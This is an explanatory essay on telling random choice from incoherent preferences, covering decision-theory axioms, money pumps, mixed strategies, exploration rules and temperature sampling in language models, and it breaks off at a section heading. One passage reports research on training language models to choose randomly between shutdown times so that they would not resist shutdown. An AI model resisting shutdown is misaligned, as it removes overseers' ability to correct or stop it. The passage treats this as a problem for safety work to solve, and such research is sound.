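# How to tell random choice from incoherent preferences

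## Random choices, choice probabilities and preferences

Stochastic choice, or random choice, is choice that varies although the question stays the same. Economists and psychologists have documented it in people since the 1950s. Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, report the consistent finding that people often choose differently when offered the same options many times. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, writes that the share of such reversals is substantial whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Language models' choices also vary, because they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token is normally a random draw from a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. Classical decision theory describes a rational agent by a fixed ranking of options from best to worst,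 with ties allowed. It is not obvious how an agent that keeps changing its answer fits that description.

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B ten times under the same conditions and picks A seven times. It may prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake. It may have no strict preference, because it values the options equally or cannot compare them, and so pick based on something arbitrary, such as which option came first. Or it may randomize on purpose because it wants a mix of A and B, like a guard who varies his route so that thieves cannot predict it.

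The count does not separate these readings. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time, so ten runs barely establish that the agent leans towards A at all. With 700 picks out of 1,000 the lean would be beyond doubt, and the agent might still be slipping, indifferent with a habit of taking the first option listed, or running a deliberate 70/30 lottery. Nor can two options show whether the agent has a stable ranking in the first place, since any split between A and B fits some ranking of A and B plus noise. That question needs at least three options, or gambles built out of one another, and answers to several menus. (A menu is the set of options offered in one decision.)

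In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak listed five ways to handle inconsistent choices. A theorist can call every deviation an error, argue that the options were not really the same, treat each reversal as a sign of indifference, define preference by how often the agent chooses an option, or write the probabilities into the axioms themselves. Their example of options wrongly taken for the same was a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now. With a language model, the corresponding mistake is to treat a prompt that lists A before B and one that lists B before A as the same question, when strictly they are different.

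### The choice, the probability and the preference

Much confusion comes from treating observed choices, choice probabilities and preferences as the same thing. A single observed choice is an event, such as the agent picking B on one run. A choice probability is the chance that the agent picks a given option from a given menu, which an observer estimates by repeating the question. P(A,B) denotes the probability of picking A when the menu is A and B. A preference is the comparison between A and B that is supposed to underlie both the choice and its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choices but is distinct from them.

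A language model's choices and choice probabilities are unusually easy to observe. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask models to choose between two portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%, answering only A or B. The sampled letter is the choice. When a model's internals are accessible, researchers can directly read the probability of each letter and the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimate the same quantities from repeated samples, as one would with people. In both cases, the preference still has to be inferred. Buchanan and Foster treat the logit as an index of utility, but they stress that the architecture does not guarantee the conditions for reading it as a stable preference, so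 those conditions need testing.

Inferring a preference from a choice probability requires a rule, and any such rule can be disputed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), which is about inferring what a person wants from pairwise choices, uses the simplest rule, that the person prefers A to B exactly when P(A,B) is above one half. Davidson and Marschak made finer distinctions. In their terms, an agent absolutely prefers A to B if P(A,B) is 1, stochastically prefers A if it is between one half and 1, and is stochastically indifferent if it is exactly one half.

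The majority rule infers the same preference whether an agent picks an option 51% or 99% of the time. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) find this inference reasonable at 99% but hardly so at 51%, where it makes more sense to say that the agent finds both options acceptable. They use a method from Peter Fishburn (1978), which sets a cut-off λ between 0 and 1 and counts an option as acceptable if its choice probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option on the menu. For the agent that picks A at a true rate of 70%, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so both options are acceptable if λ is 0.4, but only A is if λ is 0.5. Ok and Tserenjigmid don't name a correct value of λ and instead work with all values at once.

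The majority rule also fails when an agent mixes deliberately. An agent that wants a 70/30 lottery between A and B would turn down A for certain, so "prefers A to B" describes it poorly, even though it picks A more often.

The coherence axioms of classical decision theory restrict preferences. No single choice can violate them, because one choice of B is compatible with many different rankings. They restrict choice probabilities only when combined with a rule of the kind just described. The alternative is to write new axioms for the probabilities themselves, as Davidson and Marschak did with two versions of transitivity. The weaker version requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time.

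### Completeness, transitivity and independence

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Someone who can rank any two flats by rent and size, but has no view on whether a flat is better than a houseboat, violates completeness. Having no view differs from ranking the two equally. If the houseboat became slightly cheaper, someone who had thought them equally good would now prefer the houseboat, but someone who could not compare them might still have no view.

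Whether rationality demands completeness is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many reject the demand, though most decision theorists still want incomplete preferences to be *extendible*, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Ok and Tserenjigmid keep the two matters apart for the same reason: completeness concerns whether an agent is decisive, transitivity whether it is consistent. (Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" more narrowly, for the probability that a model's answer is one of the labels on the menu.)

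Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A traveller who ranks the train above the bus and the bus above the car must rank the train above the car. Transitivity and completeness together give a ranking.

A test of transitivity can show a cycle that isn't in the agent's preferences if the agent has to answer. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, let participants put off a choice at a small expected cost. They describe someone who picks x over y and y over z but declines to choose between x and z. This person's preferences have a gap but no cycle. If the experimenter had required an answer, the person might have picked z, and the data would have shown a cycle. A prompt that allows "A or B only" also forces a choice.

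The independence axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose an agent prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £40. If whichever option it picks is available only with probability one quarter, and it otherwise gets nothing, the choice is between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. The agent must then prefer the 25% chance of £30, because its decision makes no difference in the other three quarters of cases. Many people instead prefer the certain £30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of £40 in the second. The axiom is unrelated to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third option is added.

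As *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, these axioms and continuity, a more technical condition, together entail expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. The word "incoherent" is therefore vague unless we specify which axiom fails. An agent can satisfy transitivity but violate independence, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may violate neither.

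### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent holds A, so it accepts a trade of A for C, and then a trade of C for B. Because it strictly prefers A to B, it will then give up B and a small payment, say a penny, to get A back. The agent now holds A again but has lost a penny, and the trader can repeat the cycle, so after a hundred rounds the agent has lost a pound.

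The argument assumes that the agent considers each offer as it comes and that its preferences don't change. The loss is certain because the agent always accepts all three trades. An agent that accepts each trade only 70% of the time sometimes stops before completing the cycle, so how much a trader can extract from it has to be calculated separately.

### Why switching condemns an agent in one theory and not in the other

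In deterministic theory, an agent that strictly prefers A to B must always choose A from a menu of the two. Choosing B even once is a violation, however many times the agent is run. Economists express this requirement through the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, under which an agent that accepts A and rejects B from some menu must not accept B from any menu that also contains A. The agent that picks A seven times and B three times fails this requirement unless A and B are tied.

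Davidson and Marschak warned that treating every reversal as a tie would probably make indifference all-pervasive. Suppose there is a row of a hundred cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one grain more sugar than the last. A person asked repeatedly to choose between neighbouring cups will occasionally reverse their choice on every pair. If each reversal is a tie, and ties are transitive, the person is indifferent between the unsweetened cup and the sweetest, even though they can tell those two apart every time.

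Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether ties explain switching by showing 308 people in the UK and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times each. With ties allowed, about a quarter of them made choices that all fitted a complete and transitive ranking, and about a fifth also satisfied expected utility. About half of these consistent people revealed at least one tie between different lotteries. So indifference explains some of the switching that looks irrational, but for most participants it could not explain all their choices. People also became more consistent with practice, even without feedback. The choices of 57.5% of participants within the last round fitted a ranking without ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. A person's repeated answers are therefore not independent draws from one fixed distribution. Separate runs of a language model come much closer to that, because each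 starts from the same prompt with no memory of the others.

When choices are probabilistic, switching between options does not show that an agent's preferences are incoherent, because an agent with stable preferences also switches. If P(A,B) is 0.7 on every run, the chance of picking A ten times in a row is under 3%. Cycles also appear by chance. A noisy agent with the ranking A, B, C could easily choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. If it is asked about each pair once and its answers are independent, about one round in six will produce a cycle.

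The opposite error is just as easy to make. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example in which x beats y four times in five, y beats z two times in three, and z beats x two times in three. These probabilities form a cycle, which no fixed ranking explains if the agent picks the better option more often than not. Yet if someone asks about each pair once, the three answers look transitive about 62% of the time. The two agents differ in their choice probabilities, which a single round of questions hardly reveals. For gambles, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) likewise holds that nobody can test expected utility theory on random choices without a model of where the randomness comes from.

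### One agent asked often, or many agents asked once

Most models in this field can describe either a population or a single individual. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, describe one shop where we know how many customers bought Italian wine and another where we know how many bought French cheese, but we don't know whether they were the same customers. In this example, the choice probability is a share of a population, and the question is whether people with different but stable preferences could have produced it. The same mathematics describes one individual who randomises and whom we watch long enough to learn the odds.

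Aggregate choices may not show whether individuals choose randomly or have fixed preferences that differ from person to person. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) makes this point about the logit rule, a common formula that turns the scores of options into probabilities. The rule can describe agents who each receive a fresh random shock at every choice, or agents who each have a permanent quirk and always choose the same way. If the agents do not influence one another, the aggregate is identical in both cases. Asking the same agents twice distinguishes the cases. With a 70/30 split, an agent's two answers agree 58% of the time if the shocks are fresh and always agree if the quirks are permanent.

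A group's choices can look incoherent even when its members' preferences are coherent. Take three people with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive, yet two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns that treating pooled choices as those of one representative agent can make mere differences in taste look like irrationality. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) describes a population whose choice frequencies no mixture of rankings can reproduce, although almost all of its members are individually rational.

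If a single agent instead draws one of those three rankings at random before each answer, the choice probabilities are the same, but differences between people no longer explain the cycle. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a firm republican or as a socialist. A random utility model, in which the agent draws a whole ranking at random and then follows it, describes this politician exactly, yet most people would still call him inconsistent. Repeated samples from one language model are like the politician's statements, because they all come from one agent. Answers pooled from several models are like those of a population, and may show a cycle that no individual model has.

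The first question about the agent that picked A seven times in ten is whether it has any reason to randomise. If it is a language model, the next question is how much of the variation the sampler adds. The remaining questions are which kinds of noise violate which axiom, how to measure incoherence and test for it (researchers disagree on whether variance alone counts as incoherence), and what the agent loses by choosing randomly over a series of decisions.

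## When a rational agent has reason to randomise

If option A is worth 10 to an agent and option B is worth 4, an agent that always picks A gets 10. An agent that picks A seven times in ten gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. No split beats 10, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. This is the Bayesian argument against randomising, and it also applies to plans with many steps. Once an agent has utilities for the outcomes and probabilities for the states of the world, at least one non-random choice is as good as any random one.

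*Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) describes a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. The example assumes a 10% chance of an officer, a loss of 20 for a ticket and a loss of 1.1 for stopping. Running the sign therefore has an expected loss of 2, so the driver should stop. Tossing a coin to decide would have an expected loss of 1.55. If the loss for stopping were also 2, tossing a coin would do no harm but bring no benefit, since the driver could just as well stop out of habit.

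The argument assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which rules out a taste for mixing. It also assumes that an option is worth the same whether the agent picks it outright or lets a coin pick it, which fails if someone else is reacting to the agent's strategy. The agent must have had time to work out its probabilities and be able to carry out each fixed plan it is comparing. Even under these assumptions, the argument permits random choice wherever no option is better than the others.

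### Options the agent does not rank

An agent that ranks A and B equally, or cannot compare them, has no reason to pick one over the other and may choose at random. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) work out how an observer could recognise these two cases and distinguish them from a third, in which the agent knows what it likes best but sometimes tries something else.

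An agent that randomises only when indifferent has a ranking with ties, and it sometimes picks an option exactly when that option is among the best on the menu. Two conditions characterise this behaviour. First, if the agent sometimes picks an option from a menu, it must still sometimes pick that option when other options are removed. Second, if it sometimes picks x when only x and y are on offer, and sometimes picks y from a larger menu that includes x, it must also sometimes pick x from that larger menu.

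Suppose an agent is choosing between a houseboat, a flat, and the same flat at a higher rent. It always takes the cheaper flat over the more expensive one, and when offered the houseboat and one of the flats, it picks each half the time. Offered all three, it takes the houseboat half the time and the cheaper flat half the time. This breaks the second condition, because the agent sometimes picks the more expensive flat over the houseboat but never picks it from all three. No ranking fits these choices, because it would have to tie the houseboat with both flats while placing one flat above the other. The natural explanation is that the agent cannot compare houseboats with flats.

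For indecisive agents, Ok and Tserenjigmid keep the first condition and relax the second. The second now requires the agent to sometimes choose an option from a menu only if that option sometimes beats *every* option the agent does choose from it. The more expensive flat never beats the cheaper one, so the agent no longer violates the condition by never choosing it. They count two options as tied, rather than merely incomparable, only if both compare in the same way with every other option.

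An agent that experiments has a complete ranking, picks its favourites most often, and never picks a lower-ranked option more often than a higher-ranked one. For example, someone might choose the best restaurant available nine times in ten and the second best otherwise. Neither indifference nor indecisiveness could explain why this person never goes to the worst of three restaurants but goes there one time in ten when the only alternative is one of the other two.

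Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The conditions for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on which choice probabilities are zero, so even an agent that picks x over y 99% of the time can pass as indifferent, and an agent that gives every option some chance passes automatically. This seriously limits their use on language models, because the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities gives every possible token a chance above zero. Finite samples add another problem, since an option with a 1% choice probability fails to appear in 100 runs about 37% of the time. The condition for experimentation uses more of the data, but it does not isolate curiosity either, because Ok and Tserenjigmid show that an agent whose scores for the options carry independent, identically distributed errors also satisfies it.

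One proposal in AI safety is to train agents to choose randomly where they ought to have no preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests giving agents preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time. He argues that such agents would stay useful without resisting shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same shutdown time. They define lacking a preference between two options as choosing randomly between them.

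The order of the options turned out to have partly driven the first language-model results, so the October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments with the order randomised. It measures randomness between shutdown times on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split. Four language models score between 0.65 and 0.88 after this training and at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. Almost all of the randomness remains when the order is held fixed.

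The paper also considers whether the training merely adds noise. In one test, the models could accept a trade that made a later shutdown more likely and slightly raised the expected score, but made the work worse at every shutdown time. After this training, Qwen3-14B accepted the trade 44.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% after ordinary training. Noise that pulls choices towards an even split cannot move a rate from above 50% to below it. However, only two of the four models crossed 50%, one of them narrowly, and the researchers found no sampling temperature that made an untrained model equally random for comparison.

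### Opponents

In a penalty kick, the kicker wants to shoot to the side that the goalkeeper leaves open, and the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side of the shot. This is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a shot scores if and only if the two go different ways. If the goalkeeper dives left with probability q, a shot to the left scores with probability 1 − q and a shot to the right with probability q. Unless q is one half, the kicker has a better side and should always use it. But then the goalkeeper should always dive to that side, and the kicker should switch. The same reasoning applies to the goalkeeper. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player goes left with probability one half.

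At q = ½, though, both sides are equally good for the kicker, and he would lose nothing by shooting left every time. His own payoffs therefore give him no reason to mix, let alone at 50/50. If he suspects that the goalkeeper dives right slightly more often than left, he should always shoot left, as the averaging argument implies. In equilibrium, he shoots left at the rate that makes both sides equally good for the goalkeeper. Suppose, for example, that the goalkeeper's club pays double for saves on the left. If the kicker shoots left with probability p, diving left now earns the goalkeeper 2p and diving right earns 1 − p, which are equal when p is one third. In the new equilibrium the kicker shoots left only a third of the time, although his own payoffs haven't changed. The goalkeeper, whose payoffs did change, still dives left half the time.

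The puzzle does not arise if the opponent learns the strategy before moving. If the goalkeeper knows the probability p that the kicker will shoot left, the kicker scores with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. He scores half the time if he mixes evenly and never if he always shoots to one side. The averaging argument fails here because the goalkeeper's dive depends on the kicker's strategy. Icard regards such cases as trivially favouring randomness. He finds the choice less obvious when the goalkeeper cannot observe the strategy but is good at predicting it, so that the kicker's leaning towards the left is evidence that the goalkeeper will dive left. Some philosophers and game theorists argue that this case also favours randomising.

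John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that equilibrium rates can arise without anyone randomising. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly between occasions in ways that only that player can observe. For example, the kicker's foot may feel a little better on one side today. If the kicker gets a private bonus of 0.1 × a for shooting left, where a is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the goalkeeper gets an independent bonus of the same kind for diving left, then each player almost always has a strictly better side and chooses it. In the original game, each goes left exactly when his own bonus is positive, which happens half the time.

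The same method works when saves on the left count double. The goalkeeper then dives left about 51.7% of the time, which makes the left slightly worse for the kicker. The kicker shoots there only if a is above about 0.33, which happens on 33.4% of kicks. As the private bonuses shrink towards zero, the two rates approach one half and one third, their values in the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria can be approximated like this in almost all games, a result known as *purification*. The choices look random to an observer who cannot see the bonuses, although each follows a definite preference. Formally, this is a random utility model.

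Another reading places the randomness in the opponent's beliefs. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on coin flips. If the kicker's 50/50 mixture describes only the goalkeeper's uncertainty about the shot, the kicker may have decided days ago to shoot left, for his own reasons. In equilibrium, each player's beliefs about the other make every action in his own mixture equally good. Players then need no reason to mix, but an observer can test much less, because a kicker who always shoots left fits the theory as long as the goalkeeper has not noticed.

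### Limited time and limited memory

Icard argues that an agent has essentially two good reasons to randomise when nobody is reacting to its strategy. One is that it has run out of time to think, and the best option it has found so far involves chance. A kicker with a fraction of a second left cannot build a reliable model of the goalkeeper, but he knows that choosing each side with equal probability scores half the time in the simple game, whatever the goalkeeper does. With more time to think, he might have found a better fixed choice.

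Icard calls this reason banal. It fits a view he cites from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that for every randomised method there is a better non-random one that takes more thought. Icard's other reason, limited memory, is a counterexample to that view. It applies even to an agent that can work out the best policy without effort.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. Leaving the motorway at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second exit leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. But he is absent-minded, and when he reaches an exit he cannot tell whether he has already passed one.

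A fixed rule has to treat both exits alike. "Always exit" yields 0 and "always continue" yields 1, so the best fixed rule yields 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw every time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

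This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then ends up in the disastrous area 1/3 of the time, at home 2/9 of the time and in the motel 4/9. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit yields 1.25.

The averaging argument still holds for a coin tossed in the bar. If the driver tosses once and then follows "always exit" or "always continue" all the way, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. He can beat both rules only by drawing again at each exit, which gives him some chance of continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second. No fixed rule available to him can produce that sequence. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that drawing afresh can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may pass through the same situation twice without knowing it, and not if he merely forgets in other ways.

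The paper is better known for a puzzle about what the driver should think when he reaches an exit. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit on an average of two out of every three trips, so when he is at an exit he should assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that, with this belief, he maximises his expected payoff by continuing with probability 1/3 rather than 2/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected.

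Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They let the driver decide only about the exit in front of him and take his behaviour at the other one as given. There is a 0.6 chance that he is at the first exit, where continuing is worth 2 given his plan for the next, and a 0.4 chance that he is at the second, where continuing is worth 1, so continuing is worth 1.6 on average. Exiting is also worth 1.6 (0.4 × 4). He is indifferent, like the kicker in equilibrium, and has no reason to depart from the plan. An online essay with the same title, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests that he could instead recompute the plan at each exit. All sides accept that the best plan made in the bar includes randomness.

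Randomness can also help an agent to learn. Icard describes an agent that watches coin flips and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, the two being equally likely beforehand. It has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. An agent following this rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but after 500 it is barely better than chance, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. If the agent also switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time however long the sequence continues. The random switch lets it recover from a misleading tails, which it lacks the memory to weigh against the other flips. A third memory state would also help, but more thinking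 with the same two states would not.

Icard also returns to the stop sign example, supposing that the driver will meet 35 signs. Each stop wears the car more than the last, so that K stops cost a total of 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop 32 times and run the sign 3 times, at a total expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who doesn't keep count can't follow it. Always stopping costs 28.1, while running each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, so randomising achieves most of the saving that counting would allow.

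Language models in the shutdown training are in a similar position. Each model answers the same prompt 32 times in separate runs, and the reward for choosing a shutdown time falls as more of those answers choose it. A single agent with a record of its answers could alternate between times, but these runs have no access to one another's answers, so the model can spread its choices only by randomising. Randomising therefore increases the model's reward during training whether or not it prefers one shutdown time to another, so its random choices are weaker evidence that it lacks a preference.

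### Exploration

Someone who eats at the same restaurant every week can order the dish they know or try another. Suppose the known dish is worth 6, and a new one is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, or 4.4 on average. On their last visit, they should order the known dish. On earlier visits, trying the new dish has additional value because they can keep ordering it if it is good. Trying it lowers tonight's expected value by 1.6 and raises that of every later visit by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so they should try it if they have at least two later visits.

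They should also try it tonight without leaving the choice to chance, because tossing a coin would only average the better plan with a worse one. In this example, then, the value of information is a reason to explore but not to randomise. Icard makes the general point that an agent with prior beliefs about the rewards has an optimal plan for exploring that needs no chance device. Computing that plan exactly is usually infeasible, and many practical methods use randomness because it takes little computation. This is Icard's argument from limited time again.

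The *epsilon-greedy* rule is the simplest of these methods. With a small fixed probability ε, the agent picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the option with the best record. Under *Thompson sampling*, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, the agent draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an option therefore equals the probability it assigns to that option being the best.

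Suppose option A has succeeded in 7 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks B 5% of the time. An agent using Thompson sampling, starting with every success rate equally likely, picks B about 27% of the time, because two tries are little evidence about B. If A had succeeded in 70 of 100 tries and B in 10 of 20, the Thompson sampling agent would pick B only about 4% of the time. The epsilon-greedy agent would still pick B 5% of the time, and would continue to do so after a million tries.

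*Index rules* give each option a score and pick the highest, with no randomness except perhaps to break ties. In upper-confidence rules, the score is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried it. In a common version, the bonus is the square root of 2 ln(t)/n, where t is the total number of tries and n is the number for that option. With 7 successes in 10 tries for A and 1 in 2 for B, the scores are about 1.40 and 2.08, so the agent is certain to pick B. If B keeps paying off half the time, its score falls with each try until A overtakes it. John Gittins found an index rule that is exactly optimal when options pay independently and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate. An agent following it explores as much as it should, and anyone who knows its history can predict its next choice.

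That predictability does harm only when the payoffs depend on it, as they can against an adversary. Suppose that in each round an adversary places a prize of 1 on one of two options and nothing on the other. If the agent follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can predict the next pick and put the prize on the other option. After 1,000 rounds the agent has won nothing, although one of the two options must have held the prize at least 500 times. An agent that tosses a fair coin each round wins 500 on average, provided the adversary has to place the prize before the coin lands. More refined methods learn from past rounds but keep some randomness, and their average shortfall per round against the best single option goes to zero as the rounds continue.

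Icard similarly separates experiments meant to learn something from experiments meant to convince a third party, such as a government agency. A researcher who only wants to learn should assign patients to treatment or placebo in whatever way is expected to be most informative, and on the Bayesian view this never requires chance. But a sceptical agency may look for the flaw in any particular assignment, or reject every trial without random assignment. A researcher who has to convince such an agency has a reason to randomise, because the agency's verdict depends on how the patients were assigned.

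### Signs that an agent has a reason to randomise

A noisy agent's choice probabilities also respond to payoffs, so such a response does not by itself show that the agent has a reason to randomise. Which payoffs change the probabilities is more informative. If saves on the left become worth twice as much to the goalkeeper, a noisy goalkeeper who favours options with higher payoffs will dive left more often. In equilibrium, the kicker's probabilities change instead. An agent that randomises to protect itself should also stop once its opponent becomes predictable, and its successive choices should show no pattern that the opponent could exploit.

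People are better at randomising than psychologists once thought. When experimenters ask people to write down random sequences, they produce too few long runs. In Rapoport and Budescu (1992), a study Icard describes, participants instead played a competitive game for money, and most of the easily detected patterns disappeared. A few players used simple fixed strategies and did as well as or better than a random strategy would have. The averaging argument predicts this result if those players had correctly spotted a pattern in their opponents' play.

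If an agent randomises because its memory is limited, the randomness should appear when a fixed rule becomes too long to remember. Icard reports an experiment by Machado (1993) in which pigeons pecked a left or right key and earned food for using all sequences of a given length equally often. Pigeons routinely learned the best rule for single pecks, which is to alternate. They also learned the best rule for pairs, which is left-left-right-right. For triples, the shortest perfect rule is a cycle of eight pecks. No pigeon found it, and almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing. One can run the opposite test on a software agent by giving it a record of its past choices. If it was randomising to make up for a missing memory, it should switch to a fixed pattern.

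Exploration should decline as evidence accumulates and stop on the last round, when the information can't improve any later choice. It should increase if the agent learns that many more rounds are coming. An epsilon-greedy agent fails all these checks unless someone programs ε to decrease, even though its random choices produce useful information.

A language model that answers the same question in separate runs, with no opponent, no feedback and no use for variety across runs, has only one of these reasons to randomise, which is that it ranks neither option above the other. One way to test whether it is indifferent is to improve A slightly, like the houseboat that became cheaper, but enough that the model always chooses the improved version over the original. If the model still splits its answers between the improved A and B, it was not indifferent. Either it has no ranking of A against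 B, or it finds them so hard to compare that noise outweighs the improvement.

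## What temperature changes in a language model's choices

A language model can rank A above B and still answer B on some runs, without having any reason to randomise. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, turn the prompt into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits into the probabilities from which a sampler draws each token. Temperature enters through the softmax. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

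P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose that only three tokens matter, A, B and C, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of A is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Other temperatures give different probabilities:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
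|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.6 to 1 |

Temperature changes how far apart the options' probabilities are but not their order, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot reorder them. The odds of A over B are exp((u_A − u_B)/T), so halving the temperature squares the odds. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Division by 0 is undefined, so programs implement "temperature 0" by taking the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*. At very high temperatures, all tokens become about equally likely, including the many thousands that are not answers to the question.

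For answers of one token, the majority rule therefore infers the same preference at every temperature above 0, but rules that depend on the strength of a preference may not. Under Fishburn's rule, whether B is acceptable depends on the ratio of its choice probability to A's, which was 0.43 for the agent that picks A 70% of the time. If this agent is a language model at temperature 1, the ratio rises to 0.65 at temperature 2 and falls to 0.18 at temperature 0.5. With a cut-off λ of 0.5, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore makes B acceptable. At temperature 0, the model's choices don't show how strong a preference is, because a lead of 0.01 logits and a lead of 10 produce the same constant answer.

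### Softmax sampling as a noisy comparison

Buchanan and Foster show that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding noise to the logits and picking the highest total. Each token's total is

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Tεᵢ,

where the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

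We can derive the softmax formula from this by first dividing every total by T, which doesn't change which one is highest. The winner is then the token with the highest uᵢ/T + εᵢ, or equivalently the lowest Wᵢ = exp(−uᵢ/T − εᵢ). For any positive t, Wᵢ exceeds t when εᵢ is below −ln t − uᵢ/T. By the Gumbel formula, this has probability exp(−rᵢt), where rᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T).

That is also the probability that an alarm ringing at random, rᵢ times an hour on average, is still silent after t hours. Choosing the lowest W is therefore like setting one alarm per token and choosing the token whose alarm rings first. Alarm i first rings at time t with density rᵢ exp(−rᵢt), and each other alarm j is still silent then with probability exp(−rⱼt). Multiplying these together and integrating over t gives the probability that alarm i rings first, rᵢ/Σⱼrⱼ, which is the softmax formula. For logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature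 1, the alarms ring 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times an hour on average, and token A's alarm rings first 67% of the time.

This makes softmax sampling an independent-noise model, in which each option has a fixed score plus a new random shock, drawn from the same distribution every time. Economists have used the version with Gumbel-distributed shocks to study people since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. They have to assume a distribution for people's shocks, whereas a language model's sampler sets both the distribution and the size of the shocks.

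The equivalence concerns only the probabilities, so it does not show that anything inside the model fluctuates. A typical sampler draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it, without adding noise to the logits. The equivalence also covers only one prompt at a time. Within a prompt, each token has a single score, so the ranking is transitive. But "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" are three prompts with separate sets of logits, and the softmax does not prevent their answers from forming a cycle.

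### Measures of coherence that move with temperature

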